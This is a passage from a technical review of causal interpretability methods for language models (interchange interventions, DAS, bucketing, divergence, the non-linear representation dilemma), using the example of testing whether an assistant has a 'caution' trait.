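Such a breakdown covers only the differences that researchers thought of in advance. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find groups of inputs from the results of the swaps. They discard the inputs that the network gets wrong and choose an alignment, for example with DAS. They then build a graph of the remaining inputs, connecting two if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions.

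If every input in a group has a line to every other, the hypothesis holds without exception in that group. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard in general, so Li and colleagues start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and add inputs as long as at least 98% of the possible lines within the group exist. They call the result a bucket. They then train a classifier to predict from an input's features which bucket it belongs to, and test it on inputs not used in the search.

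In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute the truth value of "(P and Q) or R" from six symbols, where P, Q and R are simple comparisons, such as whether the second symbol equals the fourth. The network gets 99.7% of the answers right. They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer, and DAS reached an accuracy of about 0.78 there.

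Bucketing separated the inputs for which "P and Q" is false from those for which it is true. When "P and Q" is false, the answer is R, so a place that holds only R looks the same as a place that holds the answer. When "P and Q" is true, the answer is true whatever R is, and the hypothesis fails. Swaps between two inputs of this second kind still pass, but only because every answer involved is "true".

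The score fits this explanation. If the place held exactly R, a swap would fail only when R is false in the source and "P and Q" is true in just one of the two runs. With P, Q and R each true half of the time, this happens in 3/16 of the pairs, which gives an accuracy of 0.81. The observed 0.78 therefore came almost entirely from the place holding R, rather than from a noisy measurement of the final answer.

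Li and colleagues then added "P and Q" to the high-level model as a variable and found it almost perfectly represented at a later position. They repeated the procedure at an earlier location, where the score was imperfect, and separated out P. This let them tell that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" rather than "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answers.

The method also worked on Gemma 2 2B, which had not been trained for the purpose. The model was given ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and was asked who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that it finds the name by the position of the sentence in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, but most inputs about sentences at the beginning or end of the list formed a dense group. Among new inputs, swaps within such a group were 90% accurate when a classifier picked out the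 group using only the position, and 98% accurate when the classifier used features of the network's activations.

A dense group can also be misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues learned a subspace for the language spoken in a city, with an accuracy of only 14.3%. Bucketing found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of around 98%. They conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The 98% is weak evidence even for English and Spanish, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer "English" unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would pass.

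The caution example has the same problem. A swap that copied nothing would produce two perfect groups of eight, one with all the cautious inputs and one with all the bold ones. A swap that copied the answer letter would also produce two, one for each layout. A group supports the trait hypothesis only if it contains both trait values and both layouts. If the model had a separate habit for each situation, such groups would contain only four inputs, all about the same situation, and a search for the largest group would find the eight cautious inputs first. Researchers could avoid this by making each situation a point in the graph and joining two situations if swaps between inputs with different trait values succeed with both layouts.

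Now suppose caution exists as a variable but affects only some situations. The network might compute a degree of caution from the description and use it for the folder and the payment, while its answers about medicines and forecasts depend on something else. The folder and the payment would then form a group, and medicines and forecasts would remain unconnected. The overall score would be 75%, the same as for two narrower traits, but with two narrower traits, medicines and forecasts would form a second group.

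The direction of a swap matters too. Copying activations from a medicine prompt into a folder prompt might change the answer, while copying them the other way has no effect. This would suggest the network computes its caution in both situations but uses it only for the folder. Li and colleagues draw a line between two inputs only if the swap works in both directions, so researchers testing a trait should also record each direction separately.

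With hundreds of situations, the classifier could use labels such as whether the action is reversible, whether money is at stake and whether the user seems upset. Testing the classifier on new inputs is essential, because a search for dense groups will find some even among random failures. Li and colleagues also note that someone still has to supply the initial hypothesis and alignment, and that most of their hypotheses had a single variable.

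### Covering fewer inputs more accurately

Once researchers know where a hypothesis holds, they can restrict it to those inputs or use different high-level models for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed this approach in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* because they found partial scores hard to interpret. They point out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the high-level model might be mostly right or completely misleading.

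Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the first four layers, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, simple models of the calculation that stored one number or the sum of two were all partly accurate. They concluded that the network moves from one stage of the calculation to the next at different layers for different inputs. Their combined model therefore assigns each input to one of several simple models. A layer might already hold the sum of the first two numbers for some inputs but still hold only one number for others.

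One of the simple models is trivial. Its only variable is the final total, so it specifies no intermediate steps and scores 100% in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues define the *strength* of a hypothesis as the share of inputs it assigns to the other models. Given a required accuracy, their algorithm finds the simple model that can cover the most inputs at that accuracy, removes those inputs, and repeats the search on the rest.

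They also fine-tuned the network on a logic task with 64 inputs. When the required accuracy was 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two of the combined models covered 75% and 88%. When it was 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. A lenient threshold can therefore hide differences between hypotheses that a stricter one would reveal.

For a trait, the trivial model has only a variable for the answer letter. It would pass every swap near the network's output, even though it includes no trait. If caution affects only the answers about folders and payments, researchers can claim that the hypothesized model applies to all 16 inputs with 75% accuracy, or only to the eight about folders and payments with 100% accuracy. The narrower claim is more informative because it states where the trait variable has an effect.

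But combined models can also score well when the network has no single trait variable. If the network has four separate habits, four models with one habit each will together cover every input with perfect accuracy, and that score would support the rival explanation of separate habits. A combined model is evidence for a trait only to the extent that the same variable covers several situations.

### Dropping the inputs that do not fit

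Mueller and colleagues and Li and colleagues both remove every example in which the model gives the wrong answer to the base or the source. This makes sense for a task with right answers, because if a network can't add 17 and 25, a failed swap between addition problems may show only that the network is bad at addition.

With a trait, only the hypothesis defines a right answer. If a bold description fails to make the network bold, that is a wrong prediction by the trait model rather than a mistake by the network. Removing such inputs before the test discards evidence against the hypothesis, which comes close to circular reasoning.

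Suppose the network uses its degree of caution in three situations but always suggests asking a pharmacist about medicines, even when the assistant is described as bold. Of the 256 pairs, 32 have a base about medicines and a bold source, and all of them fail, so the accuracy is 87.5%. The usual filter removes the two inputs with a bold assistant and a question about medicines. Of the remaining 196 pairs, 12 fail, so the accuracy rises to 94%. If the researchers drop the medicine question altogether, the accuracy rises to 100%, although the network hasn't changed.

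Researchers can reasonably remove inputs for reasons unrelated to the trait, such as when the network answers with neither A nor B. If they remove inputs for reasons related to the trait, they should report the accuracy with and without those inputs, along with the share of unmodified runs that the trait model predicts correctly. In this example, that share is 14 out of 16.

Another solution is to take the expected answer from the network's own behavior. Muratore and Mathis tried this with Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 79.7% of the training set correctly. They trained one subspace to transfer the model's own probabilities for the four options from one question to another, and a second to transfer the correct answer. On held-out pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, swapping the first subspace transferred the model's wrong answer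 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the second. Muratore and Mathis argue that the correct answer describes the task, whereas a swap is meant to test the model's state. On the benchmark's usual score, which includes only questions the model gets right, the second subspace was slightly ahead, 71.5% to 70.0%.

The counterpart for a trait is to measure how cautious each description actually makes the network. Researchers could estimate this from ten situations and use the result as T when they predict swaps in ten others. If a description meant to make the network bold has little effect, its T would be close to the default assistant's, and they could keep it in the test. The two sets of situations have to be separate, because a T estimated from the answers it is supposed to predict would only restate them.

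### Scoring graded behavior

Caution varies by degree, and counting matches discards most of this information. Suppose the trait model predicts the probability that the network chooses the cautious option after a swap, with the following results for three pairs.

| Pair | Without a swap | Predicted after the swap | Observed after the swap | Same option ahead? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.35 |
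| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 | No | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.00 |

A match count gives two successes out of three. It counts pair 1 as a success although the swap produced little more than half of the predicted change, and pair 2 as a failure although the error is much smaller. The average error is 0.16. Without a swap it would be 0.35, so a suitable score is

1 − (average error with the swap) / (average error without it) = 1 − 0.16/0.35 ≈ 0.55

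This score is 1 for a perfect swap, 0 for a swap that changes nothing and negative for one that makes the predictions worse.

Some graded measures give any large effect a high score. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, compares how much a swap raises the probability of the source's answer with how much it lowers the probability of the base's answer, and treats higher values as better. This works when the source's answer should replace the base's completely. But a moderately cautious source should make the base run moderately cautious, so a swap that makes it extremely cautious has failed. A trait test therefore needs to measure how far the result is from the prediction, for example with the squared error that Mueller and colleagues use for their task with Mary and John.

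The high-level model also has to predict the size of a swap's effect. The simplest way to get this prediction is to put the source's description into the base prompt and run the unmodified network. If the network then chooses the cautious option with a probability of 0.7, the swap should produce the same probability. However, a swap could also pass this test by copying the description's wording instead of the trait. To rule this out, researchers can take a plain instruction and a story that make the network equally cautious in some situations, and check whether swaps from each have equal effects in other situations.

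When the output is free text, a judge model can score how strongly each reply shows the trait, as with the 0 to 100 sycophancy ratings in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. If replies to the same unmodified prompt typically differ by 10 points, even a perfect swap will seem to miss its target by about 10 points. Averaging over many replies reduces this error.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) scored whole probability distributions this way. They gave language models lists of up to 20 statements like "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. According to the prevailing hypothesis, a model stores the position of the right statement and looks up the name there. They found that this positional lookup works well at the beginning and end of a long list but becomes imprecise in the middle, where models also rely on the queried word and on a direct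 pointer to the answer.

The combined causal model adds up the contributions of all three mechanisms, with weights fitted to the results of swaps in Gemma 2 2B. A similarity score compares its predictions with the network's actual probabilities on swaps not used for fitting, and ranges from 0 for distributions that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. The combined model scored 0.95. The position hypothesis scored 0.44, which is worse than the score of about 0.50 from giving every name the same probability. A caution test could combine general caution with habits for particular situations in the same way, and the fitted weights would show how much each contributes.

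A graded measure can show that swapping a learned subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole state. As *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, a match count can't show this if whole-state patching already gets every pair right.

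## How a learned swap can overstate the network's own effect

DAS can select any direction whose swap produces the predicted answer, even one that the network may hardly use in ordinary runs. A caution subspace found this way could therefore change the answer through a pathway that the model does not use when it reads a description of a cautious assistant. The learned swap can even have a larger effect than whole-state patching, though whole-state patching copies the entire activation at the same location.

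### A working direction made of two idle neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. From an input x, it computes the hidden values h = (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

so the network simply returns its input. The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, so changing it does nothing, and Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. The second is *dormant*: its output weight is 2, but its value is 0 on every input.

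Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the swap replaces | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The amount along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| All three neurons | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the two idle neurons equally. The amount along it is 0.71 in the base run and 3.54 in the source run. Swapping this amount adds 2.83 times the direction, which raises both h1 and h2 by 2. No input gives h2 this new value, and its weight of 2 adds 4 to the output. The swap works as well as replacing h3, yet replacing both idle neurons completely has no effect.

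In a test of caution, the disconnected part might be a trace of the description's wording that no later layer uses. The dormant part might be any direction that would make the cautious answer more likely but that no description changes.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 records whether the repeated name came first or second, and attention in later layers uses this record to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. DAS still found a direction for the name's position in this MLP's hidden space, which has 3,072 dimensions. The MLP's output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected.

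The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Hidden values of the layer 8 MLP | Main activation vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later weights use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
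| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the main activation vector, removing the direction's disconnected part hardly changes the effect of the swap, and copying the whole vector has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between where the network writes a variable and where it uses that variable. The MLP's hidden values will vary with the variable because its input does, and its output weights can produce a change in almost any direction, including the one that later layers use. Training does not have to link that variation to that change. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

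### What remains of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. The group, which includes the developers of DAS, regards the effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should be able to discover.

They argue that the component test would reject even the neuron that carries the signal, h3. The direction for h3 is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5.

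This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the loss worse. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, because a swap along (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives an output of exactly 5. But the direction made of the two idle neurons leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it also passes. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The objection therefore still holds in a different form, because the component test cannot distinguish h3 from the idle-neuron direction in this three-neuron network.

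Wu and colleagues also show that rotating the axes gives a network that has the same outputs but in which the supposedly illusory direction copies the input. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged this, but they answer that in a language model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with activations that bypass the MLP, and that there is good evidence that different components do different things.

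Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own search in the main activation vector found a swap that changed the answer in 70% of cases. They add that a log-odds measure can exaggerate small effects. If a swap lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference for that answer without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

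In another of their experiments, swaps made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

Both sides accept that the swaps have these effects. If swapping along a direction turns a bold assistant cautious, later layers can convert that change into cautious behavior, and Wu and colleagues are right that this is worth knowing. Claiming that a model acts cautiously *because of* a trait variable also requires evidence that its ordinary caution depends on the same activations. For the layer 8 MLP, the −8% from copying everything is good evidence against such a role. The MLP could contain two position signals that cancel out, but the result with random weights makes this a poor explanation.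 However, nobody who reported 4.2% accuracy on new sentences would have claimed to have found the variable. The risk of overstating the network's own effect is greater when researchers train and test on the same few pairs, or report only an average change in log odds.

### Activations that no input produces

The swap along the two idle neurons gives h2 a value of 2, which never occurs naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such departures from natural activations *divergence* and argue that they are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues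 prove that, among convex regions, only a box with its sides along the swapped axes rules out such combinations.

If cautious descriptions also tend to make a model more formal, changing caution alone will produce unusual combinations of caution and formality. Some divergence is unavoidable when an intervention separates traits that normally occur together.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods in language models: adding the difference between two average activation vectors, rebuilding activations from a sparse autoencoder's learned features, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the changed activations were farther from natural ones than natural ones were from each other.

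They consider divergence harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later computation, for instance because the next weights ignore it. It is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their worked example, four activations feed three units:

- Unit 1 = 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5
- Unit 2 = h2 − 0.5
- Unit 3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

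Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score puts the input in one of two classes, here labeled cautious and bold. The intervention adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average cautious vector minus the average bold vector, to each bold vector.

| Run | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
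| Cautious, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bold, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bold, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bold, case 1, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold, case 2, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both bold runs become cautious, as a trait hypothesis would predict. But in the first case, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural run. A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer that depends on an additional context value. Once this value passes 0.75, the changed run switches to the third answer, while the natural runs keep their original answers. Likewise, a swap that looks fine in the folder situation might cause strange behavior in an untested one.

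A swap can have the same problem as steering. Suppose the output is h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2, and h1 always equals h2 in natural runs, so they cancel. The base activations (1, 1, 1, 1) give 1, and the source activations (3, 3, −1, −1) give −1. Copying only h2 from the source into the base gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which matches the source's output even though h1 and h2 together never affect the output of a natural run. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

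Their remedy is to add a loss that penalizes the distance between each swapped vector and a natural average. They compute this average from the activations of natural runs that already have the variable values the swap should produce. On the earlier price-range task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, a version of the loss that ignored behavior reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes left out of training.

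Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. The average is also a questionable target, because an average of natural states may be a state that the network never reaches, or one that produces the wrong behavior. In the network with three units, the average of the two cautious vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0 and therefore counts as bold.

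### Why part of a state can do more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz derive when a learned swap has a larger effect than whole-state patching. Let Δ be the source's activation vector minus the base's. Let w be the gradient of the output, which records how strongly the log odds of the source's answer respond to each activation. For small changes, the effects of whole-state patching and of a swap along a direction d are

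whole state: w·Δ

direction d: (w·d)(d·Δ)

The second formula multiplies the output's response to d by the difference between the two runs along d. If we split the whole space into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

Suppose the two runs differ only in the first of two activations, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both, so w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, and so does swapping the first activation alone. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.21 because it also raises the second activation by 0.35, although the two runs don't differ there. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. If the output responded only to the second activation, whole-state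 patching would have no effect, but swapping along the new halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted answer's probability. Suppose the source run gives its own answer a probability of 0.90. A swap that reproduced this probability would have a loss of 0.11, while one that raised it to 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent therefore favors directions that push the probability above its value in the source run. These directions lie between the natural change and the direction to which the output responds.

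Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models, beginning with the last activation vector before the output. Patching the whole vector there reproduces the source's output exactly, so the natural effect is known. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the natural effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the natural one, depending on the model. They then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error, which penalizes effects that are smaller or larger than the natural one. The median result was 3% away from the natural effect.

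Deeper inside six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of them, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even when it could also copy one other part of the sentence, though most of the learned effects there were small. Much of the excess came from attention, because a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched one. Holding attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

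The training target matters because a single place in the network usually passes on only part of the difference between two inputs. Swaps trained with squared error to match the source's full output still had larger effects than whole-state patching, by nearly as much as swaps trained with cross-entropy. When swaps were instead trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, their effects stayed close to it.

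These results change how benchmark rankings should be read. *CausalGym* compares methods on pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which a model should continue with "is" and "are" respectively. It scores each swap by the change in log odds. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS scored 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for probes and 3.17 for the difference between average activations. Subtracting each method's score on the control task with arbitrary answer words put probes first at 4.24, followed by DAS at 3.34 and the difference in averages at 3.09. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the DAS scores before this subtraction are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching, so DAS's lead is poor evidence that it locates variables more precisely.

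They propose a reporting check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, allowing for one other part of the sentence that may have to change with it.
2. Divide the learned effect by this natural effect, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

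They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The table shows this check on a small Qwen model given the input "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each effect is a share of the change caused by replacing the whole input.

| Place | Learned direction | Whole-state patching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
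| Last vector before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", the learned direction has about the same effect as the network itself. At "cherished", attention accounts for 89% of the learned effect. A map based on DAS alone would make "cherished" look more important than "sweet".

### A sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

Of the variables researchers have tested this way, sentiment is the closest to a trait. It is a property of the text rather than the model's own disposition, but many different words can set it, and it affects how the model continues. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for it with short invented movie reviews whose adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. The model then had to complete "This movie is".

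In Pythia-1.4b, swapping a single direction learned by DAS produced 109.8% of the change in log odds between a positive and a negative review. The swap covered every position in a layer, so patching the whole state at those positions would produce exactly 100%. A direction from a probe reached 71.1%, and one from the difference between average activations reached 73.9%.

The extra 9.8 points are not reliable. Tigges and colleagues reported the best layer for each method. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment from three random starts, the average was 114.7%, with a 95% range from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. In five of the other six models they tried, the effect was either not reliably above 100% or fell below it. The exception was Pythia-410m, at 198.8%, though its range also included 100% after a correction for the small number of runs. The training objective rewarded ever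 larger effects, but only at the adjective, whereas the score came from swapping at every position.

The figures of 71.1% and 73.9% are better evidence for a sentiment variable than the 109.8%, because neither method used the model's output to choose its direction. On real movie reviews, the DAS direction learned from the invented reviews reversed the model's judgment in 53.5% of 460 pairs, compared with 17.4% for the difference in averages. The DAS effect was 47.0% of the full change, so it didn't exceed the network's own effect. It still isn't clear whether DAS found a better sentiment direction or one to which the output responds more strongly. As in the metaphor study, the swap could also have copied a prepared answer, because a positive review always called for a positive word and the swap included the last position.

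### Checks for a trait claim

The same comparison works for caution, but only on suitable pairs. The predicted answer is always the source's own answer in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, but often isn't in the caution example. If the base and the source have different layouts, whole-state patching may copy the answer letter or the layout along with the trait, and a good trait direction should do better. Researchers should therefore measure the effect size on pairs that differ only in the description, and use pairs with different layouts to find out what the swap copies.

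Suppose an assistant described as bold is deciding about the folder, and the log odds of the cautious option, A, over B are −3. Describing the assistant as cautious instead raises them to +2, a difference of 5. At the chosen place, patching the whole state raises them from −3 to −1, an effect of 2, while swapping along the learned direction raises them to +3, an effect of 6. The learned swap counts as a success because the answer changes to A, but its effect is three times what the place naturally passes on, as measured by whole-state patching, and larger than the effect of rewriting the description.

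The researchers could then retrain the direction with 2 as its target for this pair. The answer would stay B and the accuracy would fall, because this place alone doesn't determine the answer. If the prompt puts the situation before the description, they could instead swap at every position from the description onward. Whole-state patching would then have the full effect of 5, and a direction that reproduced it would change the answer without exceeding the natural effect.

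Researchers should also compare the patched activations with natural ones. The natural counterpart of each patched run uses the same base prompt with a cautious description. Researchers need several such descriptions to see how much natural cautious runs differ from each other, and they should compare the patched vector with individual runs rather than with their average. Measuring the size of the change is not enough, because a swap along one direction never moves the vector farther than whole-state patching does but can still produce a state that natural runs don't. In later layers, researchers can look for units that are active only in patched runs. Testing unrelated questions and new situations can also reveal side effects that the original test would miss.

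Researchers can also test the components of the direction separately. Inside an MLP, the output weights determine which part of the direction has an effect and which part has none. Researchers can rescale the effective part to length 1, swap along it alone, and measure how much each part differs between natural cautious and bold runs. If the effective part hardly differs and swapping it alone has little effect, the full direction probably depends on a dormant pathway. In the main activation vector, the later attention heads together can respond to every direction, so this test requires knowing which later components use the trait. Makelov and colleagues could rely on three heads that earlier research had identified. Researchers starting a search for caution won't have such a list, so they need to do whole-state patching first.

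## Why flexible mappings and rival models weaken a perfect score

Suppose a caution subspace passes on every pair of inputs and has no larger an effect than whole-state patching. The score still depends on how the researchers translate activations into variables and which high-level models they compare. With a flexible enough translation, a network can appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't follow. Several incompatible algorithms may also pass every swap, even when the translation is strict.

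### A mapping that contains the answers

DAS translates activations with a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if any invertible function φ may take its place. A swap then consists of applying φ to both activation vectors, exchanging some coordinates and applying φ⁻¹ to the result. They prove that for any network and any algorithm for its task, some φ makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, under five assumptions:

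1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The unmodified network solves the task.

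The caution example shows how the proof works. If the 16 inputs are numbered, φ can map each input's activation vector to its number written twice, so input 5 becomes (5, 5) and input 12 becomes (12, 12). The first coordinate stands for the trait. Copying it from input 12 into input 5 gives (12, 5). No input produces this combination, so whoever constructs φ can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The two numbers identify the source and the base, which determine the trait model's prediction. If that prediction is A, φ⁻¹ can send (12, 5) to an unused activation vector that makes the network answer A. Doing this for all 240 mixed combinations gives a perfect score.

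The same method works for a copied persona word, four separate habits or any other high-level model that gives the same 16 answers. It also works with infinitely many texts, because uncountably many activation vectors produce each answer.

The assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random. The third fails for models that can never make certain tokens the most probable, but this seems to be rare. More importantly, the theorem guarantees that φ exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned φ would work on new inputs.

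### Perfect scores in untrained networks

To see what can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and trained it on swaps. They began with the hierarchical equality task from the first DAS experiments. Rotations again did badly in the third layer, but the reversible network was nearly perfect in all three layers. The earlier finding that the two comparisons are available only in the first layer therefore depends on the restriction to rotations. With the most complex mapping, an untrained network with random weights scored over 80%.

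They then tested Pythia networks with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task from the GPT-2 experiments, in which a network should name Mary as the person John gives the book to. The high-level model has one variable, for whether the giver's name came first or second. Networks of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

A random network doesn't solve the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. It is possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and the mapping can send those runs to activations that produce the right answer. The unmodified runs would still be wrong, which is another reason to report their accuracy next to the IIA.

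Training changed how complex the mapping had to be to score well. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Rotation scores followed the model's performance most closely. Sutter and colleagues lean towards seeing this as support for linear mappings, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

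Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network stores in another form. If they allow any mapping, success is uninformative. They also have no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

Geiger and colleagues had already run a control for linear mappings in 2023. They applied DAS to random networks that performed at chance on the equality task, which had 16 numbers as input. With small hidden layers, DAS couldn't raise the IIA. The IIA rose only when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the input, which gave DAS many more random mechanisms to search through. They took this as a sign that DAS can't build entirely new behavior out of random structure.

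This is only partly reassuring for traits, because the caution example varies just three things, while an activation vector has thousands of entries. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the model, with the same prompts and subspace size.

Test cases that differ enough from the training cases can also expose a mapping that has learned too much. The mappings for the name task worked on new sentences, but the IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing.

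### Linear mappings that join unrelated directions

Allowing only linear mappings reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model has an extra neuron that records the subject's gender and affects nothing. The false hypothesis is that gender determines the verb, with "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman".

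Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base "The man next to the counter" has the values (−2, −1), and the source "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Swapping along the direction halfway between the two axes adds 2 to each of the base's values, which gives (0, 1). The number value is now plural, so the verb changes to "are", as the false hypothesis predicts.

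This resembles the direction made of two idle neurons, but here the model uses the direction for number all the time, so looking for dormant directions wouldn't reveal the problem. *Parasite Features* reports finding such combinations in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations.

The unmodified model's answers rule out the gender hypothesis, because it writes "is" after both subjects. A trait test might lack this safeguard. If all the cautious descriptions were formal and all the bold ones casual, a hypothesis about formality would predict every unmodified answer correctly. DAS could then link a trace of formality that the model doesn't use to whatever direction makes the cautious answer more likely.

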